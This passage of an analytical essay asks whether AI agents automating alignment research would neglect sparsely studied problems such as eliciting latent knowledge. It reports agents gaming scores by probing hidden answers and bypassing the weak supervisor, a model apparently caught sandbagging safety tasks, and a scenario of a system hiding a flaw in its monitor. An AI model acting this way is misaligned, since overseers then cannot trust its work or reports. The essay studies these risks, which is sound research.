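Faster agents on the well-studied problems would now make little difference. Even if they finished those problems instantly, the project would be only 7.5 times as fast as it was originally. Doubling the speed-up on the sparsely studied problems, from 1.5 to 3, would make the project 9.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law.

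The figure of 5.8 also assumes that people move to whatever work remains. If 80 of the researchers stayed with the well-studied problems and 20 worked on the rest, those 20 would need 6.7 years, and the project would be only 1.5 times as fast. Even if everyone moved, a hundred people may not be five times as productive as twenty on a problem where nobody knows how to start.

### When a missing problem stops the plan

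Both calculations assume that somebody works on every necessary problem. If nobody ever starts one, the plan can't succeed, however quickly agents finish the others. But a problem is necessary only if no other result can take the place of its solution. For example, a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision might make a separate solution for latent knowledge unnecessary.

The effect of neglect depends on whether the developer notices it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find a solution and wrongly believing that you have one. A developer can delay deployment if it knows it can't elicit a model's latent knowledge, but has no reason to delay if it has overlooked the question. Even if one developer delays, a less careful competitor might not.

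### The overall safety assessment

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the research ends in an "overall safety assessment" of the next AI system, an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment could be a detailed safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. The estimated risk has to be low, and it has to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems with an estimated 1% risk would be scheming.

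Each generation of agents helps assess its successor. If the successor will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the generation after it. A mistake in one assessment can therefore weaken all the later ones.

The assessment combines many results, which is hard even when each one is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%.

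But the papers might all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is, the risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

or about 50 times the first estimate. Every paper could have reported its experiments accurately.

Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of such correlations: agents share weights, training data and training methods, human reviewers share biases, and studies share assumptions and techniques. They mostly discuss results that are wrong or badly combined, and mention the breadth of the research only in a footnote. But agents that make the same mistakes might also overlook the same questions.

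### Do copies of a model make the same mistakes?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much independent judgement a group of agents provides. They had ten copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between any two copies' errors was about 0.70. For N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters is

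N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten copies were worth 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Forty copies were worth hardly more. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten of them worth roughly 2.2 independent forecasters.

Preference optimisation seems to cause part of the similarity. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.56 before this training and 0.80 after it. The questions test common misconceptions, though, so models may look more alike on them than on other subjects.

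Larger models from different companies also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

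These numbers depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that researchers have to choose a baseline, and that their choice affects how much agreement looks excessive. Some agreement would occur even between models that had nothing in common, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting to everyone.

People make correlated mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. A team of human alignment researchers would also have blind spots in common, as the small literature on latent knowledge suggests.

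All of these studies examined the errors that models or programmers made on assigned tasks. None tested what they would leave out if they had to decide what to investigate, so it is a guess that those who make the same errors would also leave out the same problems. The closest evidence is that Wen and colleagues' agents kept proposing self-training before they had seen any results.

If the guess is right, extra agents offer much less protection than they seem to. Suppose each of ten agents has a 50% chance of overlooking latent knowledge. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is about one in a thousand. Now suppose all ten share one agent's choice 70% of the time and choose independently otherwise. Their choices then have a correlation of 0.70, and the chance that all ten overlook it rises to about 35%.

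### How an unexamined problem disappears

Most things that go wrong in research leave some evidence that a reviewer could find, but a question that nobody asked doesn't.

| What happened | What the assessment contains |
|---|---|
| Agents looked for a failure and found it | A bad result, which raises the estimated risk |
| Agents ran a weak test | A result with a lot of uncertainty |
| Agents misread an experiment | A wrong conclusion that a reviewer might catch |
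| Several studies shared an assumption | Results that seem independent until someone compares the methods |
| Nobody asked the question | Nothing |

Suppose agents studying the next system never work on latent knowledge. They run thousands of honesty tests that compare the system's answers with facts the researchers already know, and the system does well. Reviewers check a sample of the papers and find them sound. A careful analyst then raises the estimated risk slightly because the tests share methods.

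Although nobody has made a mistake in any individual step, the system may still withhold information that no human has, such as a flaw in the software that monitors it. The honesty tests could not reveal this, because researchers had to know the right answers to score them. No experiment failed and no two papers disagree, so nothing prompts the analyst to add uncertainty for the question that the research left out.

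Researchers sometimes record what their papers leave out. Chen and colleagues warn that they optimised against only ten alignment failures, that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anyone who used the study in a safety assessment could take those warnings into account, but researchers can't list omissions they haven't thought of.

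A developer could also discount everything agents produce, because it knows they make mistakes. This would make the developer less confident in the whole assessment, which is some protection against omissions as well as errors. But it would have to guess how large a discount to apply, and it still wouldn't know which question to investigate next.

Someone could instead check whether the research is broad enough, but Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks that people systematically misjudge. A reviewer can find an error in a paper by reading it carefully, but has to think of a missing topic independently, and there is no complete list of the ways a new kind of system could be unsafe.

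A larger body of research makes gaps harder to notice. A thousand papers may look comprehensive even if they all address variations on a few questions. People could ask an agent to choose the most important papers, but then they would be relying on that agent to notice what was missing.

### Could the freed researchers fill the gap?

Wen and colleagues reply that agents will give people time for the neglected questions. The 5.8-fold speed-up above already assumes that this happens. If it didn't, the project in that example would be only 1.5 times as fast.

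People may be able to leave the well-studied work to agents safely. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on alignment failures with benchmarks did no better when they started from experienced researchers' ideas. Experienced researchers might therefore achieve more by working on problems without benchmarks. But they could end up managing agents. David Africa's forecast of how quickly AI will take over alignment work includes an aggressive scenario in which researchers are managing mostly or entirely AIs by mid-2027. In his moderate scenario, agents can do open-ended experimental work by then but can't run a full research cycle.

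Even if everyone moves, they may run out of time. Suppose the dangerous system would have taken ten years to build, and agents make that work 20 times as fast because nearly all of it comes with a score. The system is then ready in six months, and the 100 safety researchers have done 50 person-years of work. If they started with the well-studied problems, they have finished those but done only 10 of the 133 person-years that the sparsely studied ones need.

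The gap between the two speed-ups is invented, but Bowkis and colleagues stress that capability research has faster feedback, which is a reason to expect some gap. Carlsmith agrees, in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate.

The real gap may be much smaller than in the example. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, rather than 20 times. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, so more of them can run at once. The 100 researchers could also begin with the sparsely studied problems and leave the rest to agents, which would let them do 50 of the 133 person-years in the same six months.

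### Carlsmith's bootstrapping argument

People may not have to do all the conceptual work themselves. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI agents could first take over experimental alignment research and then use it to help automate the conceptual work.

Once agents can do experimental work well, developers could have them run a huge number of experiments on how to judge research that nobody can test directly. Methods that worked could then help train conceptual researchers and check their output.

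He gives several examples of experiments that agents could run:

- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people find them.
- They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them.
- They could train a model on easy problems and see whether its skill carries over to harder ones that people can still check. This would be evidence about how it behaves on problems that people can't check.

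This may sound circular, since developers would seem to need good conceptual research to build a system that does it. Carlsmith replies that building an AI that can do physics wouldn't necessarily require doing much physics. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy automated researchers without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing much more of the experimental work they already do. But he accepts that somebody would still have to combine the evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, which is partly conceptual work.

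Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that training on easier tasks will work. For example, a developer might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Since good designs are hard to recognise, the developer might instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent could become very good at predicting them without learning what the developer wanted.

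The planted mistakes have a similar limit. They would test whether people can find errors in an argument, which is a different skill from noticing that an important argument is missing. Researchers could adapt the test by removing a topic from a collection of papers and seeing whether reviewers notice, but they could only remove topics they already knew about.

Bootstrapping also depends on little-studied work, such as weak-to-strong supervision, one of the methods Carlsmith wants agents to develop. The lack of literature may not matter much here, since Wen and colleagues' agents made rapid progress on it once they had a score. A developer would still have to decide to devote computing power to it.

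Time is probably the most serious difficulty, because the steps have to happen in order. Agents have to become good at experiments, then use those experiments to improve the evaluation methods, and then do the conceptual research. Carlsmith worries that companies will focus on automating capability research and learn too late how to automate fields where work is harder to judge. He therefore thinks developers may also have to hold back their most capable systems, even if automation succeeds.

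### The order in which automation arrives

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates the work by what it would take to automate it.

| Type of work | What it involves | Prospects for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Designing and running experiments, given an idea of what to aim for | Likely to come early, because it needs much the same skills as capability research |
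| Conceptual research | Working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it | Harder, because there is no reliable signal of progress |
| Direct alignment work | Making a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data | Already happening in part, such as when AI feedback guides a model's training |

Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although today the people who run experiments usually do it. If agents become excellent at raising scores while people still have to decide what to score, every problem that already has a benchmark could receive an enormous amount of work, but research on latent knowledge would have to wait until somebody devised a test.

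Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the empirical part, since commercial pressure will probably automate it anyway. The prospect of so much empirical work makes it more valuable to specify better things to measure. Without good measures, more work could even do harm, because developers might understand how to train a well-behaved system before they can measure whether it is well behaved, and then undo some of their success by training it to improve a flawed score.

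This order is a forecast, and the boundary between the types is less clear in practice. AI systems have already proved the natural latents conjecture, which is part of theoretical alignment, because a proof checker could confirm the answer. Carlsmith also suggests that conceptual research could be easier to automate than experiments, because an agent can consider an argument without waiting for an experiment to finish. He finds current models fairly good at philosophy, though that is one philosopher's judgement in a field where experts often disagree.

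If the forecast is right, the harm depends on how long the gap lasts. Cotton-Barratt thinks anyone who could automate conceptual alignment research well would be "approximately done", because the automated researchers could then prepare the other kinds of work and judge how far to trust the results. Until then, the goal of empirical and direct work is "not losing", or keeping AI systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. A gap of a few months might do little harm if capabilities advanced slowly. But if several new generations of AI arrived during the gap, developers would have to rely, for each generation, on methods that had worked for the previous one.

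### Problems that can wait

Some sparsely studied problems may not need an answer before people hand over the research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people only have to align AI systems that aren't much more intelligent than they are, and that those systems can then align their successors. The essay imagines 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed. That would be equivalent to 100,000 people, compared with about 600 in the headcount of technical safety organisations.

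This argument is stronger for some problems than others. Byrnes's work on brain-like AI matters only if somebody builds such a system, so automated researchers might have time to take it up later. Much of agent foundations concerns systems far more capable than today's, which may also allow a delay. Work on eliciting latent knowledge is harder to postpone, because developers may need to know whether the first automated researchers are hiding something before trusting them with the other problems.

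Speed also doesn't guarantee variety. If the 100,000 were copies of one model instead of emulations of many different people, they could finish a lot of work and still all have the same blind spots. A problem that people postponed because they expected AI to solve it might then stay neglected after the handover, and there might be no one left whose job was to notice the neglect.

Postponing a problem may also leave the automated researchers too little time to solve it. If they take over the research a year before the dangerous systems arrive, they might clear a large backlog, but with only a month they may be unable to solve any problem that requires long experiments, however many agents work on it. Developers could gain time by slowing their capability research, but to judge how long to wait, they would need to know which postponed problems were essential.

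## Can automated research be steered towards sparsely studied problems?

A laboratory can easily assign its agents to sparsely studied problems, but getting good work out of them is harder. Better training data might make agents better at problems that people have written little about, and new tests might give them a score to improve. A laboratory or funder can also reserve money for neglected problems without waiting for agents to improve, but much of that work may fail.

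### Recording how researchers work

If agents lack research judgement because people rarely write it down, people could start recording it. Before AI agents could do research, some people in the field proposed that alignment researchers save the edit histories of their documents, record their screens and meetings, and talk through their reasoning as they worked. Developers could later train models on these records, which would help alignment research more than capability research. But recording takes extra effort, and some people would find it intrusive. The proposal doesn't seem to have led to a large public collection.

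Wen and colleagues would train later AARs on the records that AARs keep, but those records come from problems that already have a score. All 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' experiments addressed failures that have benchmarks. Training on records of those methods would give a model more practice on sycophancy and none on latent knowledge, so it could widen the difference in skill between the two.

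Records of people doing theoretical research would be more useful here. Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to automate both theoretical and experimental alignment research, plans to collect data on expert researchers' judgement for models to learn from. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus, a group that applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. They suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, a skill people learn through long experience and mentorship.

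### Training on results the model has not seen

Developers could also train or test agents on problems that people solved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The agent can't have read the answer, but the graders know it. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, suggests withholding alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and checking how much of it agents rediscover. Bowkis and colleagues would use similar material to find out which training tasks improve an agent's judgement. They also suggest giving an agent the notes and code from a half-finished project and comparing its next steps with what the people working on it did next.

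Clymer's dates include the 2021 proposal on latent knowledge. Testing a model trained only on data from 2020 or earlier could therefore show whether an agent would come up with that problem.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, tried training of this kind on machine learning papers. A model received a research question and up to five earlier papers, and wrote a proposal P. The researchers then found the ten later papers closest to it and calculated

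FAS(P) = max s(P, p)

where s(P, p) is another model's rating of how well the proposal matches later paper p, and the maximum is over those ten papers. Training on papers from 2024 raised the largest model's score on 2025 papers to 69.7, compared with 63.0 for prompting alone. Experts compared 60 of its proposals with ones based on the published papers. They preferred each kind 25 times and judged the other ten pairs equal. The training helped less with planning experiments, and it made one of the three models worse at that.

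This score rewards a model for anticipating what people publish. If few people publish on latent knowledge, an excellent proposal about it may match no later paper and score badly. A single matching paper could be enough to give it a good score, but a model training on thousands of papers would see few such cases. It would learn researchers' skill along with their preferences, including any preference for easy problems. People also supplied the research questions, so the models never had to choose a problem.

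Clymer's own training proposal would avoid this by grading how agents reach a conclusion. Graders would check whether an agent responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties, on questions where the graders have no strong opinions. The agent would then have to apply these habits to problems that nobody can grade.

Commenters doubted this would work. One warned that the resulting research could be "very subtly bad" and hard to tell from good work. Another objection was that an AI system could distinguish original research from exercises that people know how to grade, unless developers withheld so much knowledge that it became a poor researcher. Clymer doesn't expect people to need methods for eliciting latent knowledge from superintelligent systems, so he might not mind if agents neglected that problem.

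### Benchmarks for safety research

A new benchmark can make a problem suitable for agents even if nobody writes another paper about it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. That benchmark doesn't exist yet, although there are narrower ones such as AuditBench, which covers techniques for auditing a model's alignment.

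The proposed benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models, and laboratories might compete for the highest score. It could also help reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks.

Whether this would reduce neglect depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. The tasks frmsaul considers suitable include resisting jailbreaks, which already receives plenty of attention. Predicting whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is sparsely studied, and frmsaul lists it among the problems that are harder to score. A benchmark made only of easily scored tasks could therefore draw even more effort to popular problems.

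Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research too, and thinks even identifying good ideas for such benchmarks would help. Bowkis and colleagues offer one way to start, which is to use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers treat the expert's verdict as the correct answer and test whether AI assistance helps non-experts reach it. This could work for established parts of agent foundations, but it would work less well for pre-paradigmatic problems, where experts disagree.

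### Turning a new failure into a test

Chen and colleagues propose a forecaster that would predict new failures in a model from its training set-up, its capabilities and the failures of related earlier versions. It might also flag risky training data before anyone trains on them. But a developer that has released ten models in succession could train the forecaster on only nine transitions between generations, and the developer's records contain only the failures that people noticed.

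Rare failures need better statistics because ordinary testing tends to miss them. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 test conversations is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

An agent trying to make that failure even rarer would usually score zero failures before and after its change, and would learn nothing.

Chen and colleagues' tool, which turns a few transcripts into a test, would probably help little with latent knowledge. It needs transcripts in which someone has already caught a model concealing what it knows, and in the hardest cases nobody can detect the concealment.

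Where tests exist but take days to run, Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which ideas will work, so that agents can try the promising ones first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides some evidence that this is possible, since its small trained models predicted the better of two ideas at least as well as frontier models did. But the training data came from public leaderboards in language processing, so the method has no data for topics without a leaderboard. A laboratory that relied on such forecasts might favour benchmarked topics because the forecasts there were more reliable.

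### When a benchmark replaces the question

Wen and colleagues wanted to know how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. On mathematics problems, their agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, the agents ran the programs to check whether they worked. Both tricks raised the score without using the weak supervisor, so they didn't help answer the question. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and only a very strict limit on the number of submissions stopped this. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods.

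People can catch tricks like these by reading the code, but a benchmark can mislead researchers even when everyone uses it honestly. Suppose researchers train models to keep particular secrets and score methods by how many secrets they recover. Agents might find methods that recover every one, but those methods could fail on a model that came to conceal something without such training, because it might store the information differently. If the laboratory then marked eliciting latent knowledge as solved, the problem would be more neglected than before, because nobody would be looking for a solution.

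Chen and colleagues' experiments used several benchmarks and a separate audit, which provide some protection. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a system that looks for its own research problems, adds another safeguard by having a fresh agent try, before work begins, to construct wrong answers that the checking program will accept. This can expose loopholes in a test, but somebody still has to judge whether the test measures the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues expect that judgement to become harder once agents also write the metrics, since a flaw in one metric would affect all the research that uses it.

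### Telling agents where to look

The simplest way to change what agents work on is to change their instructions, but general requests for originality seem to have limited effects. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas from five kinds of agent set-up, all of which asked for novelty. The ideas were still 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same research areas, and they were less varied in all of the twelve fields except mathematics.

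In one set-up, agents were asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Their ideas moved furthest from the papers they started with, but were also the most similar to one another. Asking for originality may send many agents away from the literature in the same direction. However, the set-ups also differed in other ways, and four of the five models were fairly small.

Naming a subject seems to work better. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes 13 trial runs used to develop a system that chooses its own research questions. When the instructions set the field as computer science, agents mostly proposed questions about computer systems, AI and research practice. Fujimura then removed the field and suggested societal problems that open data could help with, and 14 of the next 15 proposed questions were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions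 also changed, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that agents will work on latent knowledge if told to, although someone must first know that the problem exists and name it. Wen and colleagues' agents similarly kept to varied methods when they had assigned directions.

Rules about time are less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues barred their agents from writing a paper during the first 48 hours, because agents in earlier trials had committed to an approach too soon. But another agent could waive the rule, and the agents still settled early on approaches that didn't work.

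### Reserving a share of the budget

A laboratory could reserve a fixed share of its AAR budget for sparsely studied problems. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on AARs and reserves 10%. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues report, this would buy

$100,000 / $22 ≈ 4,500 agent-hours

which is more than five times the length of their whole experiment. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, the same money would buy about 670 hours, or four months of one person's time.

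But $22 covers only computing and model use, and a problem without a score also needs people to judge the results. Chen and colleagues' agents produced roughly one method for every 1.6 agent-hours. If a person spent an hour judging each method, the full cost of an agent-hour would be

$22 + $150 / 1.6 ≈ $116

and the reserve would buy only about 860 agent-hours.

It might be better to pay for a test first. If a researcher could build one in 500 hours, it would cost $75,000. The remaining $25,000 would buy about 1,100 agent-hours, and nobody would need to judge every method by hand. The next year's reserve could go entirely to agents. This is optimistic for latent knowledge, since researchers have known about the problem since 2021 and still have no accepted test.

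A reserve also needs a definition of "sparsely studied", or teams will relabel their existing projects to qualify. Counting recent papers would be simple, but agents could quickly write enough of them to disqualify a problem that still needed work.

### Working through a list

A laboratory can also stop agents from favouring popular problems by giving them a list and a fixed budget for each item, as OpenAI did with thousands of mathematical problems. If the laboratory also published the failures, outsiders could see which kinds of problem agents handle badly.

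Whoever writes the list then selects the problems. *Infinity Machine* can survey catalogues of open problems and pick one itself, but by default it looks for a problem whose best known result a program can check exactly. In alignment, that rule could admit a precise question about natural latents but would exclude latent knowledge. A laboratory could instead guarantee a minimum budget to each agenda in the *Shallow review*. That would cover latent knowledge and agent foundations, but not problems too undeveloped for the review to include.

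### Funding people to work on neglected theory

Funders can support neglected work outside the companies that build AI. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in 2025, and its first round chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects share £27 million and cover fields such as learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

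According to the announcement, applications for another round would open in summer 2026. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million of the money. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers should pursue "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's main methods fail as AI advances. This argument for variety among institutions is the same as the one for variety among agents.

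A single organisation, Resolution, has since received a larger sum. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million from the philanthropic funder, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Together, these are more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. Resolution's areas of interest include agent foundations and understanding what models know. Its founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and they plan to give each research director substantial independence to avoid the same outcome.

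They also plan to use theory to filter what agents produce. An idea would have to make sense mathematically and hold up in experiments. Using both checks might reveal false progress that either alone would miss. This is still only a plan, and the founders aren't confident that automation will work in time.

The main limit may be a shortage of experienced people to start new organisations, rather than money. Resolution's founders, some of whom worked on the Alignment Project, acknowledge this shortage and say they may worsen it by recruiting from the same pool. The grant includes a small budget for funding other groups, but how most of the money is spent will depend on one organisation's view of which theory matters.

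### An experiment on problem choice

Researchers could test whether agents would neglect sparsely studied problems by letting them choose which alignment problems to work on. The problems would need to be equally important and equally easy to check, but differ in how much people have written about them.

Researchers could prepare 20 pairs of problems, each with one well-studied and one sparsely studied member. Experts would rate importance without seeing how many papers each problem had, and both members would need tests of similar length and reliability. Newly discovered failures could supply many of the sparsely studied problems, since people can build a test before a literature exists. Agents would then divide a real computing budget between the two problems in each pair. The measure of bias would be

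B = (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − ½)

where n is the number of pairs and wᵢ is the average share of the budget that agents give to the well-studied problem in pair i. B is 0 if agents have no overall preference, 0.5 if they always spend everything on the well-studied problem, and negative if they prefer the sparsely studied one.

The precision depends mainly on the number of pairs, because running one pair many times would provide little information about other problems. If wᵢ has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across pairs, the standard error with 20 pairs is 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. The experiment could then detect an average preference of around ten points.

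Agents might prefer well-studied problems because they do better on them. To test this, researchers would assign other agents to both the well-studied and the sparsely studied problem in each pair and compare their progress. If progress was equal but agents given a choice still picked the well-studied problem, familiarity or reputation would be a more likely explanation than skill.

A further version of the experiment could vary the surveys that agents read. If surveys of equal length removed the preference for well-studied problems, a laboratory could correct it easily. If they didn't, the preference might come from training. The experiment should also give human researchers the same choices, since a bias that people share with agents would not be a reason to prefer people.

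Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Fujimura's study comes closest, because agents chose the specific questions themselves and Fujimura reported all five final runs. But the questions weren't about alignment, and nobody matched them for importance or ease of checking. The instructions also required agents to revise or discard any question that relied on AI judgements they couldn't check against public data. An agent following that rule would probably reject questions about latent knowledge, however much people had written about the topic.

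The cost of running the agents needn't be an obstacle. Giving each of the 40 problems 100 agent-hours to measure progress would cost about $88,000 at Wen and colleagues' rate, less than the $100,000 reserve in the example above. Building 40 comparable tests would probably cost much more.
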